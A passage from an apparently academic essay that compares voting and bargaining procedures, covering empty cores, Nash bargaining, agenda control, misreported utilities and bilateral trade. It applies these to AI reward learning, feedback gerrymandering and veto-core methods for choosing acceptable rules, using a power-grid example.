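| First factory alone | 3 |
| Second factory alone | 8 |
| Laundry alone | 24 |
| Both factories | 15 |
| First factory and laundry | 31 |
| Second factory and laundry | 36 |
| All three | 40 |

The efficient outcome is for the laundry to pay both factories to close, which leaves $40,000 to share. For this deal to be stable, each pair of firms must get at least what it could earn by itself. The three pairs could earn $15,000, $31,000 and $36,000, which add up to $82,000. Each firm belongs to two pairs, so a stable deal would need at least half that total, or $41,000, which is more than the firms have.

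Suppose the two factories and the laundry agree that the first factory gets $4,750, the second $9,750 and the laundry $25,500. The second factory and the laundry would get $35,250 between them, but they could earn $36,000 without the first factory, so they leave and take $10,000 and $26,000. That leaves the first factory with $3,000. It can offer the second factory a better deal, because together they would earn $15,000 and they currently have only $13,000. The laundry is then left alone with $24,000 and has a reason to make a new offer. This is a cycle much like those in majority voting, even though everyone who signs each new deal consents to it.

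Coase accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion in his reply, *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*. He followed the changing deals through six rounds, with the partners splitting each gain equally. On average the firms earned about $4,333, $9,333 and $25,333, so all three would have done better under the original agreement. They would therefore be willing to sign a contract with penalties large enough that nobody would gain by breaking it. For example, each factory might owe the laundry $10,000 per period if it reopened, and the laundry might owe $20,000 to any factory it left out of a new deal.

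This is a good answer to the claim that the firms would renegotiate forever, but it does not explain why they would settle on one particular division of the money. The $40,000 is $1,000 more than the firms earn on average from the changing deals, and they could share that $1,000 in many ways. Coase also acknowledged that the averages depend on where the firms start, how they split each gain and the order in which they make their deals. The firms' preferences therefore do not determine which division they reach when penalties end the renegotiation.

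The law can also determine whether there is a stable agreement. Robson (2012), in *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining*, analyses the same example with a group of residents in place of the laundry. If the factories need the residents' permission to operate, the core contains exactly one outcome, in which the factories close and the residents keep the full benefit of 40. If the factories need no permission, the core is empty. A small change in profits can matter as much. If the two factories earned 12 together instead of 15, the core would not be empty even without the permission requirement.

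Robson calculates that the core is empty in one sixth of three-party cases if all possible gains for the pairs are equally likely. This figure has the same weakness as the early estimates of how often majorities cycle, because real gains are probably no more evenly spread than real opinions. The true figure could be higher or lower.

Robson also shows that the cost of making deals can bring stability. In the example, suppose an agreement among all three parties costs 3 to arrange and an agreement between two costs about 2.7. Two-party deals then become less tempting and the core is no longer empty, but the three parties have 37 to share instead of 40. Legislatures get a similar effect from rules that make it hard to reopen a settled question.

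For the grid, which rules are stable depends on who can make a deal without the others. If any two groups can commit the operator to a rule, their deals can follow the same cycle as their votes. If all three have to sign, every rule is stable. The groups' utilities are the same in both cases, so bargaining theory cannot be used to determine which rules are stable from utilities alone.

### Information that rankings leave out

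A bargaining theorist can still fairly reply that utilities include how much each group cares, which rankings leave out. In the grid's rankings, each rule comes first once, second once and last once, so a voting method that uses only these rankings, and treats all groups and all rules alike, must declare a tie or choose at random. But group 2 cares far more than group 3 about the choice between A and B. With that information, all three formulas choose B when the groups have to adopt one rule outright.

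This reply shows that some of the indeterminacy Riker found comes from the ballots he considered and not from what people want. It supports collecting better information, but not necessarily bargaining. The operator could ask each group to score the rules from 0 to 10, and then the operator could adopt the rule with the highest total. If the groups answered with the utilities in the example, B would win that vote.

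The disagreement point is the part of the reply that is specific to bargaining. It records what people would lose by refusing a deal, which a ballot listing only the three rules leaves out. When a buyer and a seller negotiate over a house, each can walk away, and their own situation determines what each would then have. The grid's customers share one system, so what happens without an agreement depends partly on what the operator or a regulator decides. If that decision is arbitrary, the calculated bargain will be too. People may also have reasons to misstate their utilities or to change the disagreement point.

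Even honestly reported utilities reflect how willing people are to take risks, as well as how much they want something, because they come from choices between gambles. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country negotiating with the European Union, which it wants to join, over a tariff between 0 and 1. The country wants a high tariff and the Union wants a low one. If neither side minds risk, both Nash's formula and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution set the tariff at 0.5. If the country is more cautious, so that its utility is the square root of the tariff, Nash's formula sets it at 0.33 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution at 0.38. The country still wants the highest tariff it can get, but both formulas give it less because it is more afraid of ending up with nothing. If two groups of customers were dividing the grid's savings, the poorer group would probably be more cautious, and both formulas would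 then give it the smaller share.

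## Whether bargaining resists agenda control and misreporting

Nash's formula may still be open to agenda control and misreporting, even though it has no order of voting and takes utilities instead of ballots. Someone has to decide which options are available and what happens if the parties fail to agree, and someone has to report or estimate the parties' utilities.

### Choosing the options

Nash's formula removes the simplest form of agenda control. It compares all the products at once, so the order of the proposals makes no difference. It also never selects rule D, the clumsy version of A, while A is on the list, and adding losing rules to the list doesn't change the result.

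The Kalai–Smorodinsky standard lacks this last protection because it measures each group's gain against the most that group could get. Suppose someone adds a rule that closes every gas plant at once, worth 16 to group 3 and 0.5 to each of the others. Nobody expects the operator to adopt it, but it raises group 3's largest possible gain from 10 to 16. Rule B gives group 3 only 19% of that, so the smallest fraction under B falls from 30% to 19%. The smallest fraction under A is still 20%, so A becomes the new choice. Group 1 could get A, its favourite rule, adopted this way without changing it.

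An operator who drafts the list can also leave rules off it. Without rule B, Nash's formula selects A. Adding a rule to displace B is harder than in majority voting, because the new rule needs a product above 180 and so must benefit all three groups.

### Moving the disagreement point

Nash's formula can pick a different rule when only the disagreement point changes, so a manipulator can also try to change that point. Suppose group 3 persuades the regulator to make today's operators burn less gas if the talks fail, which raises its disagreement utility from 0 to 2.5. Group 1 might use a different tactic and try to make failure worse for group 2, such as by getting the regulator to raise group 2's bills if there is no deal. Suppose this lowers group 2's disagreement utility to −5. The table gives the products of gains when the groups have to adopt one rule outright.

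| | Original disagreement point | Group 3 gets 2.5 | Group 2 gets −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 80 | 30 | 280 |
| Rule B | 180 | 30 | 270 |
| Rule C | 50 | 37.5 | 100 |

With each manoeuvre, the group that makes it gets its favourite rule adopted. The threat against group 2 works because it makes almost any rule look like a large gain for that group, so the formula gives less weight to the difference between A and B. Gauthier's limit on the disagreement point would exclude threats like this one, but it would not stop group 3 from improving its own position honestly.

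Allowing lotteries makes the change less abrupt but does not prevent it. When group 3's disagreement utility rises to 2.5, the chance of rule C in Nash's lottery rises from 21% to 44%, and group 3's expected utility rises from 4.5 to 6.2.

Researchers who built a Nash bargain into a "moral parliament", a model for dividing a budget among moral views, ran into this problem without anyone trying to manipulate the result. They reported informally that the outcome was very sensitive to the default, their word for the disagreement point. They first assumed that if the talks failed, each view's share of the budget would go to whatever that view favoured. Most views had some option that suited them very well, so they all did better under the default than under any compromise. With a neutral default of zero, compromises appeared, but many views would have done better with their own share.

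They also gave a numerical example with two views. Measured from the way things are going now, option A gives the two views gains of 2 and 10, and option B gives them 4 and 6, so B has the larger product, 24 against 20. On the first view, suffering matters wherever it occurs, so the worst possible world is vastly worse by that view's standards. Measured from that world, A gives gains of 10,002 and 12, and B gives 10,004 and 8, so A has the larger product, about 120,000 against 80,000. Both defaults sound reasonable, and someone who knew the numbers could choose the default that produced the option they preferred.

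### A vote with a bad fallback

Voting has the same weakness when the ballot offers one proposal and a fallback. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied an official who wants to spend as much as possible and can make voters a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If a majority rejects the proposal, spending goes to a level the law has already set.

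Take the groups that want to spend an extra 0, 10 and 30 million pounds a year on the grid, and suppose each dislikes a budget in proportion to its distance from that figure. In open competition between proposals, 10 million wins. With a single official making the only proposal, the result depends on the fallback:

| Fallback (£ million) | Largest budget that passes (£ million) |
|---|---|
| −10 | 30 |
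| 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 |

The middle group decides each time. If rejecting the proposal means no extra money, the group will accept any amount up to 20 million, which is no further from its ideal than 0 is. The worse the fallback, the more money the official can get approved. In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, a highway department asks voters to pay for a new bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a budget so large that every voter would prefer a smaller one.

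The official's power in this model depends on the level of the fallback, which the official does not control, so fixing the fallback by law does not in itself reduce that power. Oregon provided a test. Its school districts had to ask voters to approve any budget above a legal base that depended on their spending in 1916, and in many districts the base was zero or close to it. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" let a district whose voters said no keep at least the previous year's spending. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) compared the periods before and during the safety net and found that it sharply limited officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat.

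This kind of vote is a bargain between an official and a majority in which only the official makes an offer. The weaker side does better under Nash's formula. If two parties who don't mind risk are dividing money and one party's fallback gets worse by £1 million, that party's share falls by £500,000. Under a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can lose the full £1 million. A real negotiation may resemble either case, depending on who can risk making a final offer.

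### Reporting false utilities

The formula also requires a measure of how much each group wants each rule. Suppose the disagreement point is 0 again and the operator asks each group for its utilities. Group 3's true utilities are 4 for A, 3 for B and 10 for C, but it reports 1, 0.5 and 10. The products become 20 for A, 30 for B and 50 for C, so group 3 gets its favourite rule, C, instead of its last choice, B.

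Group 3 reported its true ranking, so checking the report against the group's known order of preference would not reveal the lie. A ballot that asks only for a ranking would have prevented this lie. Utilities carry more information than rankings, so people can misreport them in more ways.

The other groups can exaggerate too. Suppose every group reports 10 for its favourite, 1 for its second choice and 0.5 for its last. Each rule is one group's first choice, another's second and another's third, so every product is 5 and the three rules tie. The best argument for using utilities was that they break the tie in the grid's rankings, but they don't if all three groups exaggerate equally.

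Gibbard's theorem about games already implied that a formula based on reported utilities could not fully escape misreporting. In 1979 the economists Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian worked out the effects of misreporting in a simple case. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs 2002) describes their result and later ones. In Crawford and Varian's case, two parties divide a single good, and everyone knows that each wants as much of it as possible. Only their attitudes to risk are private, and neither can claim to enjoy risk.

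Suppose two groups are dividing £1 million and get nothing if they disagree. We can record a group's utility as its share raised to some power, where 1 means that it doesn't mind risk and a smaller number means that it is cautious. If the groups report the powers *a* and *b*, Nash's formula gives the first group this share:

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

As in the tariff negotiation, a cautious group that honestly reports an *a* of one half gets only a third against a group that reports 1. But each group's share rises with the *a* it reports, whatever the other reports, so the best strategy for each is to claim that it doesn't mind risk at all. When both do this, each gets half.

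Misreporting leads to an equal split here, which is rather appealing because honest reports would have penalised the more cautious group. But the groups could have split equally without reporting any utilities. The result also depends on the ban on claiming to enjoy risk. Without such a limit, each group would always do better by reporting a higher number, so no report would be best.

The grid's customers disagree about which rule they want, and parties can lie about that too. No single lie is then best regardless of what the others do. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, proved that lying can still produce a reasonable outcome. When two parties divide several goods under Nash's formula or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, one possible equilibrium is the division that a competitive market would produce if both had the same income. Kıbrıs extended this kind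 of result to larger groups and to public goods, which everyone shares, such as the grid's reliability. But Kıbrıs also constructed a bargaining rule and two parties whose false reports, in equilibrium, lead to an outcome that wastes some of the possible gains.

### Deals that private information prevents

Parties who negotiate directly, instead of submitting reports to a formula, can also bluff. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether any procedure could stop bluffing from preventing deals that would benefit both sides. Their model has one seller, one buyer and one object. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not to the other, and the two values are statistically independent. Each value can fall anywhere within a certain range, and the two ranges overlap. Both parties care only about their average gain in money, either can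 refuse to take part, and no outsider contributes money.

Under these assumptions, no procedure can ensure that a sale takes place exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved this for procedures in which people do best by reporting honestly. Their proof extends to every other procedure because, if people lie in a predictable way under one, another could collect their true values and make the same adjustments for them.

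Dowding's house sale, where the seller's limit was £280,000 and the buyer's was £300,000, can fall through if neither knows the other's limit. Suppose each limit could be anything from £240,000 to £340,000 with equal probability. Each side writes down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In an equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found for this game, the seller asks for about £291,700 and the buyer offers about £288,300, so there is no sale, even though any price between their limits would have suited both.

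In this equilibrium, the parties trade only if the buyer's limit is at least £25,000 above the seller's. About 44% of the worthwhile sales fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the parties still get about 84% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure would give them more on average. An outsider would have to contribute at least £16,700 per negotiation to make all the worthwhile sales happen, which is as much as the parties could gain from the average negotiation.

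The theorem has limits. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's can only be 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale and nobody gains by lying. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, found that efficient trade is also possible if the value people put on money depends on how much they have, as long as private information doesn't affect their utilities too strongly. The loss is also sometimes modest. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, found that a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains when the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

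Trade in ordinary markets comes close to full efficiency when there are many buyers and sellers, according to the earlier work that *Efficient Bilateral Trade* reviews. But each of those buyers gets a separate object, whereas a rule for the grid applies to everyone. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement. If people's values are private and independent, under very mild conditions the probability that the group approves a worthwhile proposal falls to zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows that the proposal is worthwhile.

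One customer among millions has almost no effect on whether the proposal succeeds, but may pay less or receive compensation by claiming to dislike it. If enough people do this, the money runs out. A majority vote between yes and no avoids this problem because nobody can gain by voting against their own preference. The vote may adopt a proposal that harms the losers more than it benefits the winners, but voting does not fail merely because the electorate is large.

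### Can the disagreement point and the utilities be made public?

A defender of bargaining could try to remove these opportunities by having a regulator announce the disagreement point before the talks and refuse to change it, so that group 3 could not alter it later. This would help, and the Oregon study suggests that setting the point at a decent level would protect the weaker side. But the announcement would do much to determine the outcome, so the groups would have good reason to fight over it. If they settled that fight by voting, Riker's doubts would apply to the vote.

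The regulator would also have to resist appeals, even those decided impartially. Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and random walks in the bargaining problem*, imagined a divorcing couple who can ask a court to settle the ownership of a vase before they divide everything else. The court is equally likely to favour either of them, so an appeal moves the disagreement point slightly in a random direction. In one example, Nash's formula already gives the first party the most it could get. An appeal can lower its payoff but not raise it, so the second party gains on average from every appeal. The second party also gains under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but much less.

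People may view even a fixed disagreement point differently. One group may expect today's operators to cope well without the AI system, while another expects blackouts. Zeuthen's argument about which bargainer should give way assumes that both see the consequences of disagreement in the same way. Crawford showed in *A Note on the Zeuthen-Harsanyi Theory of Bargaining* (1980) that small departures from this assumption can change the conclusions drastically.

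The regulator might also infer utilities from what people do instead of asking for them. A factory that buys a backup generator reveals something about how much it minds blackouts. But past bargains are less informative than they seem. Chiappori and Donni, in *Learning from a Piece of Pie*, prove that if we don't know the parties' disagreement points, any division they reach is consistent with Nash's formula, whatever their utility functions are. A group may have accepted a small share because it cared little or because it would have fared badly without a deal.

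Behaviour is also harder to fake than answers to a questionnaire, since the factory has to pay for its generator. But it reflects what people can afford as well as what they want, and a household that can't buy a generator may fear blackouts more than the factory's owners do. Once people know that their behaviour will determine the rules, they also have a reason to change it if they can do so easily.

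Even a procedure that rewards honesty prevents misreporting only if people notice the reward. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reports an experiment in which participants persistently shaded their bids even when telling the truth was their best strategy.

### Bargaining without reported utilities

*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) describes a mediator who starts from some proposal and asks each party which direction it would most like to move in, rather than its utilities. The mediator takes a small step that combines the answers, giving more weight to parties whose favourite outcome is further away, and repeats the process until the answers cancel out. If a party can't name a direction, the mediator can estimate one by asking it to compare pairs of proposals.

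This blocks the kind of lie group 3 told. Suppose two groups are choosing a point between 0 and 1. The first wants 0, the second wants 1, and each loses 1 if they fail to agree. If each group's loss from a point is the square of its distance from its favourite, Nash's formula gives 0.5. If the first group instead reports the plain distance, which overstates its loss everywhere between the two ends, the formula gives about 0.42. The mediator would stay at 0.5, because the first group's favourite and preferred direction are the same in both reports. Gupta and colleagues prove that no method using only directions can always find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so the mediator's answer is a different solution.

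They also simulated ten agents choosing positions on a plane. When they distorted the reported costs of half the agents without changing the order of their preferences, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions shifted heavily in those agents' favour, while the mediator's solution stayed balanced.

But a party can still lie about its favourite. When the options lie on one line, the mediator's procedure amounts to averaging the stated favourites. For the groups that want to spend an extra 0, 10 and 30 million pounds, the average is about 13.3 million. If group 3 claims to want 80 million, the average rises to 30 million, which is what it really wants. If a vote adopted the median instead, the result would stay at 10 million however much group 3 exaggerated. So on a single issue, median voting resists lying better than this bargaining method.

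*Rational Bargaining* (2026) instead describes a protocol for an arbitrator who doesn't know anyone's utilities. The parties' moves lead to the intended agreement, but this assumes that they know each other's utilities. Three companies that have shared a grid for decades might come close to knowing them, but several million households would not.

### How numbers change the comparison

The number of participants matters more than whether the procedure is called a vote or a bargain. Suppose the operator applies Nash's formula to three million individual customers instead of three groups. One customer could then eliminate rule B by claiming that it is no better for them than going without the AI system, because that would reduce B's product to zero. In a vote, the same customer could change the count by only one. The operator could limit this power by setting a minimum score, but the formula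 would then no longer protect someone whom rule B really would harm. When a large population chooses from a short public list, a bargaining formula is therefore more exposed to misreporting than an ordinary vote, and its disagreement point gives the operator an extra way to influence the result.

Bargaining resists agenda control and misreporting better than voting does when a few organised parties know one another's business, have real alternatives to a deal and negotiate for themselves. A hospital network, for example, can't easily pretend it would find a blackout acceptable. If it bluffs too hard, it may lose a deal it wanted, whereas a strategic voter usually risks only a worse result from the same list of options. No chair can lead such parties through a series of majority votes to a rule they all dislike, because each can refuse it.

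The board that writes the grid's specification falls between these cases, and it is about as open to manipulation when it votes as when it uses Nash's formula. If it votes, an engineer who drafts the proposals and chooses their order can influence the result. The order doesn't matter under Nash's formula, but the same engineer probably estimates the utilities and describes what would happen without an agreement. Raising one group's disagreement utility by 2.5 is enough to change the rule, and a board member would find that harder to spot than a strange order of votes.

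## Voting, bargaining and veto rules for AI systems

The grid's customers choose from a short list of named rules, as voters choose from a short list of candidates. But when developers train a language model on human feedback, each prompt has countless possible answers, only a few people compare any two of them, and the developers choose which answers are compared. Cycles and agenda control are therefore more likely in model training than in an election.

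### How reward learning counts votes

Developers train a scoring model, called a reward model, on people's choices. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the gap between two answers' scores into the predicted share of people who prefer the higher-scoring answer. The predicted share is half when the scores are equal and three quarters when the gap is about 1.1.

Halpern and colleagues also explain why, with full data and unrestricted scores, the resulting ranking matches the Borda count. They define an answer's Borda score as the chance that a random person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. With the best-fitting scores, each answer's predicted average share of wins equals its actual share, which is its Borda score. A higher fitted score means a higher predicted share, so ranking answers by fitted score gives the Borda ranking.

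*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green.

| Colour | Comparisons won | Borda score | Majority votes won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 of 10 | 70% | 1 |
| Blue | 6 of 10 | 60% | 2 |
| Green | 2 of 10 | 20% | 0 |

A reward model trained on all these comparisons scores red highest, although three of the five people put blue first. Red does well because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda scores generally favour answers that most people find tolerable, and that critics think this rewards blandness.

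Many developers first take a majority vote on each comparison and discard the minority's labels as noise. Reward learning then produces the Copeland ranking, which orders answers by the number of majority votes they win. Blue wins two, so discarding the minority's labels moves it into first place.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result by Xiao and colleagues that reward learning respects majorities, and picks a Condorcet winner when there is one, if a single person labels each pair. With one label per pair, the data show which option won but not by how much, much as they do after majority labelling.

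### Cycles among many answers

On the grid, each rule has a Borda score of 50%, so a reward model would score all three equally, even though two thirds of customers prefer A to B. No other set of scores would match every majority either. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, leaving ties aside, scores can agree with every majority if and only if there is no cycle. If A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C, but most customers prefer C to A.

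They also prove that a cycle somewhere among the answers becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. They assume there are at least three labelers, who each rank all the answers without ties, and that these rankings are independent random draws. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. In the more general Luce model, each answer has a weight. A labeler's first choice is drawn at random, with heavier answers more likely to be picked, the second is drawn the same way from the remaining answers, and so on. The weights must stay within fixed limits however many answers there are.

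A cycle becomes much more likely as the number of answers grows. With three labelers and equally likely rankings, any three answers have a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. Three hundred answers can be split into a hundred separate trios, which form cycles independently of one another, so the probability that none does is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%.

Mackie's objection to equally likely rankings has less force here, because the Luce model lets some answers be better than others. But the theorem keeps the number of labelers fixed as the number of answers grows. In the Luce model, the chance that a person prefers one answer to another is the first answer's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. If the weights all differ, most of a large public will prefer the answer with the greater weight in every pair, and such majorities cannot form a cycle. The theorem therefore shows that small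 panels produce accidental cycles, not that the public's own preferences cycle as they do on the grid. Developers could reduce these accidental cycles by asking more people about each pair.

A cycle may also be harmless. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers in which the first three form a cycle, but majorities prefer the fourth to each of them. Such an answer, called a Condorcet winner, becomes less likely as the number of answers grows, though more slowly than cycles become common. With three labelers, multiplying the number of answers by a hundred makes a Condorcet winner roughly a tenth as likely.

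Real comparisons give mixed evidence on how often preferences form cycles. *TASTE* (2026) examines designers' judgments of AI-generated graphics on nine criteria. On every criterion, the rate of cycles was at or below the roughly 21% expected from random rankings. This suggests that the designers shared a weak common ranking instead of splitting into camps.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports many more cycles in a comparison of AI models on a test covering 57 subjects, with measures such as accuracy and running time treated as voters. At least one cycle appeared in 51 subjects, though a subject counted as cyclic if any three of the six measures produced a cycle, which makes cycles easy to find. The result is still a warning to a board that plans to rank grid controllers by majority vote among several measures.

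*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a reward model and its training data, says that cycles in preference labels typically arise from near ties, subjective tasks and conflicts between groups of raters. When a cycle contradicts a trusted reward model, the developers' software corrects the labels or gives them less weight. This does little harm in a near tie, but when groups of raters disagree, the process settles their dispute in favour of whichever side the trusted model matches.

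Replacing people with AI raters does not remove the problem, because even a single AI rater can produce a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether language models' choices fit a single ranking with random noise, and found significant inconsistencies in every combination of model and dataset. In one dilemma about whom to sacrifice, a model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

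Developers can also use a random mix of answers instead of a single best one. A maximal lottery is a mix that no other mix beats on average in majority comparisons. For the grid's cycle, it gives each rule a one-third chance. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a mix by making it compete with versions of itself. (The method is named after Nash's equilibrium for games and does not use his bargaining formula.) Liu and colleagues see this as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does so only when there is no Condorcet winner. If 51% of people prefer one answer to every other, the lottery always picks that answer.

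Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, survey other ways to reflect disagreement, such as presenting several views or giving each view as often as people hold it. They accept that combining preferences is useful when a system must choose an action. A chatbot can describe all three of the grid's rules to its users, but the operator has to run the grid under one.

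### Agenda control through the training data

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that when majorities cycle, the answer reward learning favours depends on which comparisons are in the data. Suppose the operator trains a reward model on the grid's rules but collects only comparisons of A with B and of B with C. Two thirds of customers prefer the first rule in each pair, so A gets the highest score and C the lowest. These scores also predict that 80% of customers prefer A to C, when only a third do. As in the amendment procedure, the missing comparison would reveal the cycle.

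Adding comparisons can also change the winner. The table shows the Borda scores on the grid after someone adds a slightly reworded copy of one rule, assuming customers split evenly between a rule and its copy.

| Copy added | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Copy of A | 50% | 44% | 56% |
| Copy of B | 56% | 50% | 44% |
| Copy of C | 44% | 56% | 50% |

An operator who wants rule B to win can add a copy of C, because B beats C and then gets credit for beating both copies. This can happen unintentionally in language model training, since models naturally produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

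Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, which gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others. If C and its copy share the weight that C had alone, the three rules tie again. But the weights depend on how the developers choose to measure similarity.

Reward learning can even rank an answer below one that everyone likes less, as the agenda setter did with rule D, the clumsy version of A. This cannot happen if the reward model can give each answer any score. But a real reward model calculates all its scores from the same limited set of parameters, and the parameter values that best fit the rest of the data may reverse a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can happen under a wide range of training formulas, including the usual one.

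A newer form of agenda control is choosing who judges which AI response. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who each have time to judge the safety of one response. Alice is more likely than Bob to call health responses unsafe, and Bob is more likely than Alice to call political responses unsafe. Giving Alice the health response and Bob the political one makes an "unsafe" verdict more likely on both, even though Alice and Bob judge honestly and each still does one task.

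The researchers tested this with recorded judgments from 104 people, who each judged three of 104 chatbot responses. A program used people's earlier judgments to choose who judged what, without changing anyone's workload or the number of men and women judging each response. The researchers then trained a model on the resulting judgments and tested it on new responses. The model marked about 16% of the new responses unsafe when past judgments played no part in the assignments, and 72% when the program used them.

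That was the largest effect, and on another division of the same data the share rose only from 0% to 5%. In a separate test with 48 people's ratings of danger in traffic videos, steering moved the model's average rating by about 3.5 points out of 100 in either direction. Fixing some of the assignments by a rule that ignored past judgments reduced this influence. An ordinary election can't be steered this way, because every voter gets the same list of candidates.

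### Raters who misreport

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who lie to influence an AI system's behaviour. In the worst case, one dishonest rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, a rater who disagrees with everyone else gains this influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature no one cares about.

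Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that any method making honesty the best strategy for every rater must follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. That rater's favourite may suit nobody else, and the two options may be worthless to everyone. With ten raters, every such method in some cases achieves at most a tenth of the best possible average benefit.

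One proposed compromise estimates how much each rater values each feature of the system's behaviour, then takes the median across raters for each feature. It allows for error in these estimates by choosing the behaviour whose worst plausible result is best. Raters then gain less from lying as each supplies more comparisons. This result requires that the system can adjust each feature independently, which may not be possible on a power grid. If gas plants provide the reserve power, for example, the operator can't set reliability and emissions independently.

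These are worst-case results, and they don't show how often raters lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats raters as strategic once they understand how a developer combines their answers, and suggests voting methods that are harder to manipulate than the Borda count. A paid rater who never learns how the scores work has little opportunity to manipulate them, but a campaign group that gives feedback on a contested rule has more opportunity and a stronger motive.

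### Testing an AI system as a voting method

Developers could check whether the finished system responds properly to people's preferences, whatever happened during training. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, describe an AI system as a function:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

An AI system can be described as a function that takes a request X and the stated preferences P₁ to Pₙ of the people affected, and returns an output Y. For a fixed request, this is a social choice function, which takes people's preferences and selects an outcome. Bachmann and colleagues observe that many current systems leave out these preferences altogether, which they compare to an extreme form of dictatorship.

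Bachmann and colleagues then turn the conditions of social choice theory into tests. Participation requires that stating your preferences never gets you an output you like less than if you had stayed silent. A tester can run the system with and without each person's preferences and count the failures. Pareto optimality, one of Nash's axioms, is harder to test because no one can check every possible output. Bachmann and colleagues suggest comparing the system's output with what it would produce if it ignored everyone's preferences.

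Some familiar conditions are less useful here. A system that ignores everyone treats them all equally, so equal treatment alone proves little. In Bachmann and colleagues' version of the majority test, a system fails if a majority prefers another available output to the one it chooses. On the grid, a majority prefers some other rule to each of A, B and C, so every choice fails. The test therefore has the same difficulty Riker raised, and a tester should check for a cycle before blaming the system.

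### Deciding which rules are acceptable

An election normally picks one winner. Dong and colleagues, with funding from ARIA, instead ask which options a society should consent to at all. Each person says how much they like each option and which options they find acceptable. The method may approve all the options, some of them or none, and people choose among the approved ones later by other means. Dong and colleagues give three reasons to block an option:

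- Too few people accept it.
- It would come at the disproportionate expense of a minority.
- A clearly better option is available.

The first reason leads to a simple threshold, such as acceptance by at least half the people. For the second, they adapt the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. In this kind of core, a group's blocking power depends on its size. In a population of *n* people, a group of *s* people can block an option if it meets two conditions:

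1. No one in the group finds the option acceptable.
2. Everyone in the group prefers more than a fraction 1 − *s*/*n* of all the options to it.

A united group that makes up a quarter of the population can block roughly the quarter of the options it ranks lowest. Moulin showed that no method can give groups more blocking power than this without sometimes leaving no option.

This version of the veto core can approve options that hardly anyone accepts. Dong and colleagues therefore propose an approval-weighted version, which divides the group's size by the number of people who accept the option instead of by the whole population, so an option becomes easier to block as more people reject it. If everyone outside the group accepts the option, a group of *s* people can block a fraction *s*/(*n* − *s*) of the options. An option that fewer than half the people accept never passes.

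Suppose each group on the grid accepts any rule worth at least 5 to it.

| | Accepted by | Majority threshold | Veto core | Approval-weighted veto core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | Group 1 | Blocked | Passes | Blocked |
| Rule B | Groups 1 and 2 | Passes | Passes | Blocked |
| Rule C | Groups 2 and 3 | Passes | Passes | Blocked |

Group 3 is a third of the population and ranks rule B last. Under the veto core, it can block B only if it prefers more than two thirds of the rules to B. It prefers exactly two thirds, so B passes. Under the approval-weighted version, group 3 is half as large as the two groups that accept B, so it only has to prefer more than half the rules to B. It prefers two thirds, so it can block B. Group 1 can block C and group 2 can block A in the same way, so no rule passes.

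For the third reason, one option is clearly better than another if everyone accepts the first and someone finds the second unacceptable. If the engineer's battery rule E, worth 8 to every group, were on the list, Dong and colleagues would want only E to pass. To achieve this, they add a test that uses majority comparisons and takes acceptance into account. Options that form a cycle in these comparisons all pass or all fail together, so the test does not have to break the cycle.

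### Results on five datasets

Dong and colleagues applied these methods to 600 artificial cases and four collections based on people's judgments. In the largest collection, 319 groups of people each ranked four AI responses to an ethical question and could mark any as unacceptable. The table shows how often two of the methods broke a principle they do not guarantee.

| Source of the cases | Cases | Veto core passes an option that fewer than half accept | Majority threshold passes an option that the veto core would block |
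|---|---|---|---|
| AI responses | 319 | 52 | 50 |
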